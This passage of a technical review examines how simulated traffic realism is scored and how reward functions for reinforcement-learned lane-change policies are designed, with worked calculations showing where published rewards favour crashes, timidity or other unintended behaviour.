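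Lane changes affect the score indirectly, mostly through the turning rate, the distance to the road edge and the distance to other vehicles, because none of the ten features measures them directly. A traffic model could change lanes too rarely, or for no reason, and its score would drop only slightly.

### Training traffic to raise the score

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the next half-second of traffic without scoring the realism of the full eight seconds. Two teams have therefore used reinforcement learning to train SMART with the meta-metric as the reward. Here the simulated traffic is what learns, and it is rewarded for resembling the recording.

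Pei and colleagues built SMART-R1, published in September 2025, by training SMART with behavioural cloning, fine-tuning it with CAT-K, applying reinforcement learning and finishing with another round of CAT-K. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward is the meta-metric minus 0.77, roughly the average score at that point. Training makes the tokens in a simulation more likely if the simulation scored above 0.77 and less likely if it scored below. A penalty keeps the network's probabilities close to what they were before this stage. The last round of CAT-K is meant to restore any human behaviour the network lost while learning to score well.

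The table shows the results on the 2025 challenge. The *minADE* is the average distance between simulated and recorded positions in the closest of the 32 futures.

| Model | Meta-metric | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7814 | 1.393 m |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7846 | 1.307 m |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 1.289 m |

SMART-R1 ranked first when the team submitted it. But CAT-K, which uses no reward, had already achieved nearly three quarters of SMART-R1's improvement over SMART. About 60 per cent of the remaining 0.0012 improvement came from road users leaving the road less often. The score for distance to the nearest object, one of the features most relevant to a lane change, fell very slightly.

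The team's results for individual design choices are less certain. Adding reinforcement learning and the final CAT-K round raised the score from 0.7734 to 0.7746, but the team measured this on only 2 per cent of the validation scenes. The standard error for similar models is about 0.0003 on the full set, which implies roughly 0.002 on a sample that small. Comparing models on the same scenes removes some of this noise, and Pei and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the small sample leads to the same conclusions as the full set.

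*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) uses the same metric differently. The meta-metric gives one score to a whole group of simulated futures, without showing which of them were good, so *RLFTSim* recalculates the score with each future left out in turn. Suppose there are four futures, and the scores without each of them are 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.80, which average 0.78. The future whose removal gives 0.76 contributes most to the group's score, so it receives a reward of 0.78 − 0.76 = +0.02, while the one whose removal gives 0.80 receives −0.02. This method compares futures of the same scene, whereas a fixed threshold such as 0.77 also rewards the network when the scene is easy.

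On the challenge's test scenes, RLFTSim raised SMART's score from 0.7824 to 0.7867, compared with 0.7856 for CAT-K. These figures include an assumed perfect score for red lights, because older entries have no score for that feature. The assumption adds about 0.001 to CAT-K's score, and subtracting a similar amount from RLFTSim's score would put it almost exactly level with SMART-R1.

The gains are small partly because little room is left for improvement. On a sample of validation scenes, exact copies of the recorded trajectories score 0.829. RLFTSim raised SMART's score on those scenes from 0.777 to 0.782, about a tenth of the way to that limit. The gain was larger, from 0.751 to 0.764, when RLFTSim started from a version of SMART trained for only one pass through the data. With the fully trained SMART, both RLFTSim and CAT-K reached their best score within one pass through the data and then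 stopped improving. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this plateau may be partly due to faults in the metric, not just the quality of the traffic.

### What a high score can hide

The metric has a problem as a test of traffic for training, because a top score does not require drivers who respond to a change in the ego vehicle's behaviour. Log replay has no such drivers and still reaches the limit of 0.829, although entrants cannot submit it because Waymo keeps the test recordings secret.

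The competition does not test such a change. Entrants must keep the program for the ego vehicle separate from the one for the other road users, but they supply both, and a good score requires the ego vehicle to drive much as it did in the recording. A lane-change policy early in training drives very differently from the recorded vehicle. Montali and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest testing entries with ego vehicles that the entrants do not control.

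Learned drivers could also be too accommodating, though for a different reason than IDM drivers. Most recorded lane changes go smoothly because people usually change lanes when there is room, or when the driver behind has begun to make some. A network trained on these recordings may learn that cars behind cope well with a vehicle moving in, without learning that this depends on the gap. A policy that forces its way into short gaps would then meet simulated drivers who cope better than real ones. None of these studies tests for this, and a high meta-metric would not rule it out.

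The score is an average over many scenes, so rare behaviour has little effect on it. If one scene in a thousand contains a driver who speeds up to shut another car out, a model that never produces such a driver loses less than 0.001. Yet only 0.0006 separates SMART-R1 from the next entry in Pei and colleagues' comparison. A policy that drives for millions of simulated seconds would meet such drivers many times if the traffic included them.

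For collisions, the metric may even reward less realistic traffic. The recordings contain few collisions, so a model scores better by avoiding them almost entirely. Several entrants in 2023 searched for combinations of paths without collisions or discarded simulations that had them. Montali and colleagues write that this can be seen as "trimming the tail of the distribution", since distracted drivers do exist and an ego vehicle that drives badly should sometimes crash. Discarding simulations with collisions can also hide crashes that the ego vehicle caused. They propose collecting more data on close calls and crashes, or creating difficult starting situations artificially.

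The simulated scenes also leave out road users who are not visible at the start. This matters for lane changes because no fast car can come into view from behind partway through a scene.

Ahmadi and colleagues partly address the shortage of unusual behaviour. They trained a version of their model to accept a destination for each car, so that users can request particular manoeuvres. In 100 scenes, they gave the ego vehicle a destination that required a different manoeuvre from the recorded one, such as a turn or lane change. With the best version, the vehicle came within two metres of the destination in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for plain SMART. Researchers could use such a model to produce cut-ins on demand, but they would have to decide how many to include and how aggressive to make them.

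Using the metric as a reward makes these gaps more serious, because training pushes the network towards whatever raises the score. The minADE is a limited check, since neither team used it as the reward in its main model. It improved slightly for SMART-R1 on the test scenes, but worsened from 1.302 to 1.315 metres for RLFTSim on the validation scenes. Neither change suggests that the traffic became unrealistic, but the minADE, like the reward metric, measures closeness to the recording, so it cannot detect poor reactions either. Penalties for changing the network too much limit the harm from training on the metric, but they also preserve any faults the network started with.

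### A reward function for the traffic

Training simulated traffic agents by reinforcement learning still requires someone to define a reward for human-like driving, even though learned agents were meant to spare researchers from specifying how people drive. Zhang and colleagues consider such rewards inherently difficult to design, and use recorded driving directly instead.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested simpler rewards by fine-tuning SMART with several reward functions and measuring the results on a fifth of the validation scenes.

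| Reward | Meta-metric | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |
| The same penalties, plus distance from the recording | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% |
| Meta-metric | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |

Penalising collisions and leaving the road, the obvious way to write a reward, made the simulated traffic safer but no more realistic, and on the full validation set the realism score fell slightly. Using the meta-metric as the reward reduced collisions by almost as much and raised the realism score. That gain in realism is less informative than the penalties' failure to produce one, because the meta-metric is also the measure of realism.

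The meta-metric still includes weights chosen by hand. Montali and colleagues gave collisions and leaving the road twice the weight of other features "in the interest of promoting safety", which came to about 36 per cent of the total. By 2025 their share was half. This weighting is reasonable for a competition, but it does not describe how people drive. A lane-change policy trained among simulated cars judged by this metric depends on these weights as well as on those in its own reward.

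## Writing a reward for safe, smooth and natural lane changes

The ego vehicle's reward is usually a sum of terms, one for each aspect of driving the designer cares about. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found no industry standards that define these categories in a form a reward could use, so designers write their own formulas. Each formula rewards the wrong action in some situation that a lane-changing car will meet, though most look sensible.

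### The usual terms and where they fail

The simplest collision term is a fixed penalty. It treats a light touch and a high-speed crash alike, so some designers make the penalty grow with speed. Abouelazm and colleagues give this version, in which x is a constant and v is the ego vehicle's speed:

collision reward = −x × (v² + 0.5)

On a motorway, the ego vehicle's own speed is a poor guide to how bad a crash is. If it pulls out at 15 m/s and a car travelling at 35 m/s runs into the back of it, the penalty is 225.5x. If it is travelling at 30 m/s and brushes against a car travelling at 29 m/s, the penalty is 900.5x, about four times as large.

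Other safety terms apply before any contact. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, charge a cost for a short *headway*, the time the ego vehicle would need to cover the gap at its present speed:

headway cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 s × v))

When the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, the penalty starts at a gap of 30 metres and reaches 0.5 at 15 metres. It covers vehicles ahead and behind, in both the present lane and the target lane, but the formula uses only the ego vehicle's speed. Pulling out 30 metres in front of a car that is 10 m/s faster therefore incurs no penalty, although that car will hit the ego vehicle in three seconds unless one of them changes speed or lane.

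*Time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, catches this case. Abouelazm and colleagues cite work that prefers it to headway because a small value almost always means danger. But it is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, so a car five metres behind another gets no penalty when both are travelling at 30 m/s. Which vehicles the term covers also matters. *LA-RL* (2025), a method for motorway driving, applies its longitudinal time-to-collision term to the vehicles in front in both lanes, which leaves out the driver in the target lane who has to brake for the ego vehicle.

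Like highway-env, Huang and colleagues use a speed term that rises linearly to a maximum:

speed reward = min((v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min), 1)

The limits in a speed term are usually constants, so the term lowers the reward of a policy that sensibly slows down in heavy rain. It also rewards overtaking a truck just before an exit, when a human driver would stay behind it for another half minute.

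Comfort terms penalise acceleration or *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Ye and colleagues give a reward of −0.8 whenever acceleration changes by more than 5.6 m/s² in one time step. If the car brakes sharply to avoid a crash and then releases the brake sharply, the two penalties add up to 1.6, which is more than the penalty of 1 for a collision. Braking is still worthwhile only because a crash also loses the car its later rewards.

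Sideways motion has a different problem. Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, measure discomfort as the average of this quantity over a drive:

(lateral acceleration)² + (longitudinal acceleration)²

Many rewards penalise lateral acceleration or jerk. Suppose a car moves 3.5 metres sideways in T seconds and its lateral acceleration follows a sine wave. The peak acceleration is then 2π × 3.5 / T², which is 0.88 m/s² for a five-second lane change and 0.22 m/s² for a ten-second one. Doubling the duration also cuts peak jerk to an eighth. Either penalty therefore favours the slower lane change, even though the car spends twice as long straddling two lanes.

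Some rewards include a fixed penalty for each lane change to stop the car from weaving. But if the ego vehicle has moved left and then detects a fast car approaching from behind, moving back incurs a second penalty. *LA-RL* penalises only lane changes so frequent that the car oscillates, but a quick return could also count as oscillation.

Finally, a target-lane term draws the car towards the lane it needs. Huang and colleagues use

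target-lane reward = 1 − |present lane − target lane| / number of lanes

On a four-lane road, the reward subtracts 0.25 per time step, before weighting, for each lane the car is away from its target lane. The penalty is the same whether the exit is three kilometres or 200 metres away, so the car gains reward by moving over immediately, even into a tight gap. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) has a term that grows as the car approaches its goal. Zhang, Li and Zhou define an "ideal lane" as the one whose nearest vehicle ahead is faster. This definition ignores distance, so a lane whose next car is 15 metres ahead at 21 m/s ranks above one whose next car is 200 metres ahead at 20 m/s.

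### A reward that makes lane changes expensive

The terms also have to work together. Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined just three of them. Their ego vehicle has a target speed of 60 km/h on a three-lane motorway in CARLA, among cars that want to drive at 20 to 40 km/h. At each decision it keeps its lane or changes left or right, and receives

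- 0.2 × v/60 for keeping the lane, with v in km/h
- −1 for changing lanes, in place of the speed reward
- a further −1 if there is a collision

Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck at 40 km/h and could drive at 60 in the next lane. Its reward would rise from 0.133 to 0.2, a gain of 0.067 per decision. The lane change itself brings −1 when staying would have brought 0.133, so it costs 1.133. Without discounting, the car recovers this after 17 decisions at the higher speed. With a discount factor γ, the change pays off in the long run only if

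0.067 × γ / (1 − γ) > 1.133

which requires γ to be above 0.944. Below that value it never pays, however long the road. The threshold depends on the speeds:

| Speed before and after | Gain per decision | Cost of the change | Decisions to recover it | Lowest useful γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 60 km/h | 0.133 | 1.067 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 40 → 60 km/h | 0.067 | 1.133 | 17 | 0.944 |
| 30 → 40 km/h | 0.033 | 1.100 | 33 | 0.971 |

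These figures assume that the car reaches its new speed at once and that the drive ends after a fixed time. If the drive ends after a fixed distance instead, a slower car receives smaller rewards for proportionally longer, so the undiscounted total is the same at any speed. The test runs may have worked this way, since the average distance was between 381 and 390 metres for all four methods. In such a drive, changing lanes to go faster can increase the total reward only if later rewards are discounted.

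The reward also penalises a lane change as much as a crash. A car that stays in its lane at 40 km/h and hits the vehicle in front receives 0.133 − 1 = −0.867 for that decision, which is higher than the −1 it would receive for changing lanes safely. The safe change can still be the better choice if a crash ends the drive, because the car then loses its future rewards.

One of the three learning methods, a policy-gradient method called A2C, changed lanes only once in fifty test runs and averaged 29 km/h, while PPO changed lanes about twice per run and averaged 42 km/h. In 25 test scenes in which a stationary car suddenly appeared ahead, A2C crashed every time and PPO crashed twice. Yet all three methods had reached similar rewards in training, so the reward gave little indication of whether a policy could change lanes.

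PPO's success shows that the reward does not rule out lane changes. But a policy that starts by choosing at random among the three actions changes lanes in two thirds of its decisions, and each change lowers the reward by 1. The quickest way to increase its reward is to stop changing lanes, and A2C apparently never learned to do better than that. The hand-written MOBIL rule averaged 42 km/h with fewer lane changes than PPO, but it used exact positions and speeds, while the learned policies received only an overhead image.

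### Opposite rewards for the same act

Three years earlier, Ye and colleagues had given lane changes a bonus. Their reward is

- v′ for keeping the lane
- 2v′ − 0.1 × (Δa_ego + Δa_old + Δa_new) for changing lanes

Here v′ is the speed divided by 80 km/h, and the three Δa terms are the changes in acceleration of the ego vehicle, the car behind it in the old lane and the car behind it in the new lane. The formula is based on MOBIL and is meant to reduce the reward when a follower brakes sharply. But braking makes Δa negative, so the minus sign increases the reward instead. The formula works as intended only if Δa counts braking as positive.

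Even on that reading, the penalty for making other drivers brake is easily outweighed. At 60 km/h, keeping the lane brings 0.75. A lane change that makes the new follower brake at 4 m/s² brings 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, if nothing else changes. The follower would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop, for the two choices to score the same. A separate penalty of 0.8 applies if the gap is too small, so how well the reward protects the driver behind depends mostly on what gap counts as too small.

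The two rewards published in June and July 2026 contain more guidance about where to drive:

| | Ye and colleagues (2018) | Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021) | Huang and colleagues (June 2026) | Zhang, Li and Zhou (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision, small gap | Collision | Collision; headway as a separate cost | Closeness to vehicles and road edge |
| Speed | Higher is better | Higher is better | Higher is better, up to a limit | Closeness to a desired speed |
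| Lane change | Speed reward doubled | −1 | No term | Bonus for moving towards the ideal lane |
| Target lane | No term | No term | Closeness to goal lane | Closeness to centre of ideal lane |
| Comfort | Large jerk | No term | No term | No term |
| Cars behind | Their change in acceleration | No term | Headway to them | Distance to them |

Huang and colleagues' most important change is to keep headway out of the reward. Training maximises the reward while trying to hold the expected headway cost below a set limit. The weight on this cost adjusts automatically, rising when the policy exceeds the limit and falling otherwise. The designer therefore decides how much close driving to allow, which is easier to think about than how much speed a short gap is worth. The other three terms still need weights, which the published table of training settings does not list.

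Neither of the 2026 rewards has a comfort term, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine earlier driving rewards that also lack one. Published formulas also still contain mistakes. Zhang, Li and Zhou write that moving towards the ideal lane earns a positive reward, but their formula and parameter table together give −20. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who implements the method as printed would train a car to avoid the lane it should be in.

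### Smooth and natural are different problems

A program can calculate smoothness from the ego vehicle's path alone, and a designer can enforce it without a reward term. Zhang, Li and Zhou limit lateral acceleration to 0.3 m/s², so crossing a 3.75-metre lane takes at least seven seconds. On their measure of discomfort, the trained policy scores between 0.6 and 1.3 in four scenarios, against 1.6 to 3.7 for IDM and MOBIL. The limit probably explains part of this difference, but it also makes a quick swerve impossible.

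How natural a lane change seems depends on its timing, the choice of gap and courtesy to others. The same path, driven with the same speed and steering, can seem natural or unnatural depending on the traffic. If the next lane is empty, nobody notices the manoeuvre. If a faster car is 20 metres behind in that lane, its driver has to brake and will feel cut off. If the ego vehicle has followed a slow truck for a minute beside an empty lane, its passengers will think it changed lanes too late. The jerk is identical in all three cases, so any comfort term scores them equally.

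Adding a term for the gap does not solve the problem, because people choose different gaps on different roads. In the NGSIM recordings from two motorways, Ye and colleagues found that when drivers changed lanes, the average headway to the car behind in the new lane was 3.14 seconds on US-101 and 1.71 seconds on I-80. A policy with a target of three seconds would wait on I-80 when people would change lanes, and one with a target of 1.7 seconds would seem pushy on US-101. Averages also leave out what the other driver is doing, such as slowing down to leave a short gap on purpose, which it would be courteous to take.

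Ye and colleagues' own policy changed lanes about as often as human drivers, but the gaps it left were unlike theirs. It made 0.81 lane changes per kilometre per lane, compared with 0.80 recorded on I-80, and left 4.7 seconds to the car in front and 4.8 seconds to the car behind. Ye and colleagues think the gaps may differ because the reward takes the following cars into account, whereas human drivers mainly consider their own advantage.

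Lighter traffic may explain much of the difference in headways. The simulation had 700 cars per hour in each lane, so cars were on average 5.1 seconds apart. The recordings had around 1,600 and 1,300 cars per hour in each lane, or 2.3 and 2.8 seconds between cars. Even a policy that took any gap would therefore have longer headways in the simulation. Judging whether the trained policy's choices were natural would require knowing which gaps it turned down and how urgent the lane change was, since urgency affects how a person would judge those gaps.

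A formula for naturalness would need to include density, speed, urgency and the apparent intentions of other drivers, with the right trade-off between them in every combination. Some researchers instead take the standard from recorded human driving.

### Why adjusting a reward takes so long

Most designers give each reward term a weight and adjust the weights until the trained car drives acceptably. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many hand-set weights, including those for changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration. It also gives a reward of 2.75 for braking when an obstacle is ahead, which counteracts the comfort penalties in an emergency. Abouelazm and colleagues note that designers have no intuitive guidelines for such weights, and that the best values may change with the manoeuvre.

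Terms can interact in ways that are hard to see from the formulas. Zhang, Li and Zhou penalise a vehicle that is less than 14 metres away along the road and less than 2.8 metres to the side, using

20 × [log₂(distance along the road / 14) + log₂(distance to the side / 2.8)]

Their car-following term sets a desired distance of 10 metres plus two seconds of travel. In a queue moving at 1 m/s, that is 12 metres, and a car that keeps exactly this distance triggers the safety penalty. The penalty is about 101 if the car is 10 centimetres to one side of the car in front, but drops to 34 if it is a metre to one side, where the lane-keeping term subtracts only 3. The combined reward therefore favours driving off-centre in slow queues. Their tests were unlikely to reveal this because traffic started at 5 to 10 m/s, where desired distances are 20 metres or more.

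The choice of units also affects how a reward balances its terms. The first car-following reward that Ye and colleagues tried was 2v − d, with −100 for a collision. Their list of variables gives the speed v in km/h and the distance d in metres. At 80 km/h and 20 metres, the reward is 140 per time step, which is larger than the penalty for a crash. With v in m/s, it would be about 24. With either unit, the reward rises as the gap shrinks, and the trained cars accelerated until they hit the car in front.

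With both quantities on a similar scale and a collision penalty of 1, the cars learned to keep a proper distance after about 800 drives. Multiplying the whole reward by 100 left the best policy unchanged but made the training updates too large to find it, so the policy learned almost nothing. A designer who saw only this run could easily have blamed the reward. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth and adding a penalty on the network's parameters solved the problem.

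Every adjustment to the reward requires a new training run, and a short run can give misleading results. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN policy in highway-env with one fixed reward. After 20,000 steps, it avoided collisions in 63 per cent of test drives and changed lanes nine times per drive. After 50,000 steps, it avoided collisions in 89 per cent, changed lanes 4.5 times per drive and drove more slowly. Someone who stopped at 20,000 steps might have raised the collision penalty and ended up with a policy that was too timid. Testing three values for each of the five weights in Zhang, Li and Zhou's reward would take 243 runs, and each of their policies needed 2,000 to 3,000 training drives.

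### Automatic tuning and rewards written by language models

Software can tune a reward by trial and error. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a system for automated parking in which a search program adjusts 14 numbers, of which 11 set the reward and the conditions that end a drive and three set the learning algorithm. The program picks values, trains a policy with them, scores the resulting drives and uses the average score to choose the next values. Trying just three values for each of the first 11 numbers would give 177,147 combinations, so the search has to be selective.

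The score comes from a measure of driving quality that the search cannot change. Someone still has to write that measure, though it only has to rank finished drives, not guide an untrained policy. Naturalness would be as hard to capture in this measure as in a reward.

Tuning the weights without a fixed measure can go wrong. When training adjusted the reward weights for *EvaDrive* (2025), a trajectory planner, it favoured easy improvements, such as small gains in comfort and progress, and neglected safety. There is also not always a single right set of weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports weights learned in repeated runs for a simulated moon landing. The resulting rewards agreed about equally well with the preferred ranking of landings, scoring 0.82 to 0.88 in the eight best runs, but the penalty for a crash ranged from a third of the reward for a safe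 landing to slightly more than the full reward.

Language models can write a reward's terms as well as set its weights. *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve as a system in which a language model writes candidate reward functions in Python and an evolutionary algorithm keeps those that score best on a small set of human-annotated drives. *LearningFlow* (2025) adds one language-model program that analyses the task beforehand and another that revises the reward between training phases. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) divides the work similarly for overtaking on multi-lane roads. In one published exchange, its reward-analysis program advises that collisions matter little in early training because traffic is light, and that the reward should emphasise smoothness and efficiency. Later revisions to the reward must then correct any risky habits the policy has learned.

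The results so far are poor. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a collision rate of 0.767 for policies trained with Revolve and 0.930 for a version that labels its own drives, compared with 0.190 for its own method, which estimates danger from camera images. The paper attributes the high rates to reward code being unable to respond to the visual scene. That can't be the whole explanation, because one human-written reward in the same comparison had a rate of 0.403, although another reached 0.817. The figures also come from the paper that proposes the competing method.

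Anvar and colleagues used a simpler method on the motorway. They had two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, rate each of the policy's actions from 0 to 10, and made the rating part of the reward. This is a form of *reward shaping*, which means giving extra reward for behaviour thought to lead to good outcomes. The models were given only the action, plus the ego vehicle's speed and the time to collision in its own lane before and after the action. They had no information about the driver behind in the next lane, so their ratings could not reflect whether a lane change was courteous.

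With Gemma's ratings added to the normal reward, the policy avoided collisions in 95 per cent of motorway drives after 50,000 steps, compared with 89 per cent without them. But its speed score, which runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, fell from 0.68 to 0.23, even though the instructions set a target of about 30 m/s when safe. Slow driving is unusually safe in this simulator because the other cars start ahead and pull away.

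The ratings may have made the policy cautious for a reason unrelated to their content. A language model that rated every action 7 out of 10 would add 0.7 to the reward at each step. Like the constant that highway-env adds when it rescales its reward, this bonus would make the policy lose more reward by crashing, even though it would be the same for good and bad driving. Training with a constant bonus of that size would show how much the content of the ratings contributes.

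Anvar and colleagues also compared three ways of combining the rating s with the normal reward R, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One averages them, giving (R + s)/2. Another subtracts 0.5 from s, adds R and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Since the sum runs from −0.5 to 1.5, rescaling means adding 0.5 and halving, which also gives (R + s)/2. Yet with Qwen's ratings and 20,000 training steps, the first method produced 73 per cent of drives without a collision and the second 96 per cent. Each was tested on 100 drives, so luck in testing cannot explain a gap this large. Either the programs differed from the published formulas, or two training runs with the same reward can differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the second explanation is right, a reliable comparison of reward functions needs several training runs for each one.

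## Testing a reward function before training on it

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before any training by describing two drives that everyone would rank the same way and adding up the reward for each. If the worse drive has the higher total, the reward function is wrong, whichever algorithm learns from it.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues tested published reward functions this way in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023). They examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020, and studied ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. Four of their eight checks identify definite faults: unsafe shaping, a wrong preference ordering, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes. The other four identify warning signs: missing terms, redundant terms, trial-and-error design, and incomplete descriptions.

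### A crash or a parked car

For the preference-ordering check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They added up the rewards without discounting because they think the discount factor is usually there to help the learning algorithm and isn't part of the task. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions. The tenth was for a motorway lane-change task in which collisions appear to be impossible.

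Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows two of these seven, then the two that passed.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's developers (2017), town driving | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019), driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
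| Isele and colleagues (2018), turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71. The reward's own formula gives about −2,342, and only that value fits the rest of their calculation.)

CARLA's developers gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka subtracted 10 for a collision, but their car offsets that penalty by driving at 5 m/s for about 0.2 seconds. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) also subtracted 10 for a collision, on a motorway, and added 0.5 for each overtaking. If their simulator ran at 30 steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assume, driving at 80 km/h for a third of a second offsets the collision penalty.

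A reward can also fail because it penalises waiting. In one case, the crash scored 175 and the parked car scored −3,711, mostly because the parked car lost reward every second for not driving at its desired speed. Another of the seven failures matters less because it comes from a racing video game that Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

### How many kilometres per crash

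Passing the ordering check is a low bar, because it only compares parking with a certain crash. The *indifference point* is the crash risk at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the point is where

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For Isele and colleagues' reward, driving and parking have equal returns when −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835, where p is the share of trips completed without a crash. Driving has a higher return than parking as long as fewer than about one trip in six ends in a crash. At that rate, a car completes five trips and half of a sixth before it crashes. Each trip is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per crash. For LeTS-Drive it is 1.02 km per crash. The seven rewards that failed the ordering check have no indifference point, because driving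 has a higher return than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from alcohol. Even LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, would favour a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers. That ratio implies an estimate of about 2,000 km per crash for the drivers.

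The calculation has a simple general form. Suppose a reward gives r for each kilometre, subtracts C for a crash and gives nothing to a parked car. On a trip of L kilometres, the completed drive returns rL and the drive that crashes halfway returns rL/2 − C. Setting the expected return of driving to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = C / (rL) − 1/2

The distance per crash is L × [p / (1 − p) + 1/2], which simplifies to

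**kilometres per crash = C / r**

The break-even crash rate does not depend on the length of the trip. A car that crashes once every D kilometres earns rD between crashes and then loses C, so it breaks even when D = C/r. With r = 1 and C = 50, that is one crash per 50 km. On a 10 km trip, a completed drive returns 10 and a drive that crashes halfway returns −45, so p is 0.82. If the trip is longer than 100 km, the car has earned more than 50 by the halfway point, and the reward fails the ordering check too.

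*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. With r = 1, matching that rate requires a penalty of C = 800,000. The paper also cites 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco, where driving is more difficult, so the right penalty depends heavily on where the car is and which crashes count.

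The four-lane highway-env task is far from both figures. A car driving at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane earns 0.5 per second, or 16.7 per kilometre, and the crash penalty is 1. If a car that never sets out scores zero, the indifference point is one crash every 60 metres. Raising it to one crash every 800,000 km would require a penalty of about 13 million.

Besides copying human crash rates, a designer can choose C by expressing every term in money. Knox and colleagues suggest this approach because it lets the designer add terms without inventing weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, the figure it uses for reductions in small risks of death, at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, a penalty of $11.6 million per death sets the indifference point at one death per 11.6 million km.

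### Would such a large penalty work?

A very large crash penalty can teach the policy not to drive. Suppose the policy earns r = 1 per kilometre, loses C = 50 per crash, and crashes once per kilometre early in training. It then loses a net 49 for each kilometre it drives, so it does best by standing still and never learns to drive better.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose two remedies. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the penalty can start small and rise to its full value as the policy improves. In the example, a penalty below 1 would keep the beginner moving, and a penalty of 50 would be harmless once the car drove more than 50 km between crashes. The reduced penalty is a temporary aid and doesn't change the reward that defines the task.

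This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they list such a demonstration as future work. Crashes would also become too rare to teach the policy much. By the time the penalty reaches 800,000, the policy must already drive more than 800,000 km between crashes, or parking becomes the better choice again. The HighJax training run of 15 million one-second steps covers at most 450,000 km, so a policy with the average American crash rate would probably crash once or not at all, which is too few crashes to distinguish it from a policy twice as safe. A designer can use a penalty of that size to define good driving, but the policy will have to learn it from more frequent events, such as near misses, or from deliberately difficult traffic.

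### What the indifference point cannot predict

A more serious objection is that the indifference point compares driving with not driving, whereas training mostly compares one way of driving with another. Suppose the reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, and every trip ends in one or the other. If the crash probability is q, the expected return is

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

The indifference point is a crash on half of trips, but the return is highest when the crash probability q is as low as possible, so the best policy is the safest one available. This holds for any goal reward g and crash penalty C, because the return is g − q(g + C). Changing g or C moves the indifference point but doesn't change which policy is best.

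Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used nearly this reward in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, but also gave −1 for leaving the road. They penalised their policy for departing from human driving too, and it had at-fault collisions in 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of nine-second simulated test scenes. Without that penalty the rate was 2.1 per cent, still far below one trip in two. Both rates are unsafe by human standards, since even 0.6 per cent means an at-fault collision about every 25 minutes.

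The objection also applies to the rewards that failed the ordering check. CARLA's reward gives 501 for the crashed trip but 1,003 for the completed one, so a policy that can finish safely earns a higher reward by doing so. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the trained car will crash often. Knox and colleagues say that a wrong ordering shows that a reward is flawed, but not how severe the flaw is.

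The checks detect a reward that favours the wrong action when safety and progress conflict. If a broken-down car blocks the lane, the ego vehicle can wait, but a reward that penalises a long wait more than a crash will favour driving into the car. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the ego vehicle needs to leave its lane and the only gap is too short. The checks also show when return is a poor measure of safety. In the HighJax run that Rachum and colleagues describe, crashes became more frequent while the return was still rising.

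For lane changes, the calculation is more informative if it compares pulling out now with waiting. In an example with the four-lane reward and a discount factor of 0.95, the ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane behind a truck travelling at 25 m/s, and could drive at 30 m/s in the next lane. It can pull out into a short gap now or wait ten seconds for a safe one. The faster lane is assumed to stay clear afterwards.

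| Choice | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Wait ten seconds, then change lanes safely | 8.0 |
| Pull out now without a crash | 9.3 |
| Pull out now and crash | −1 |

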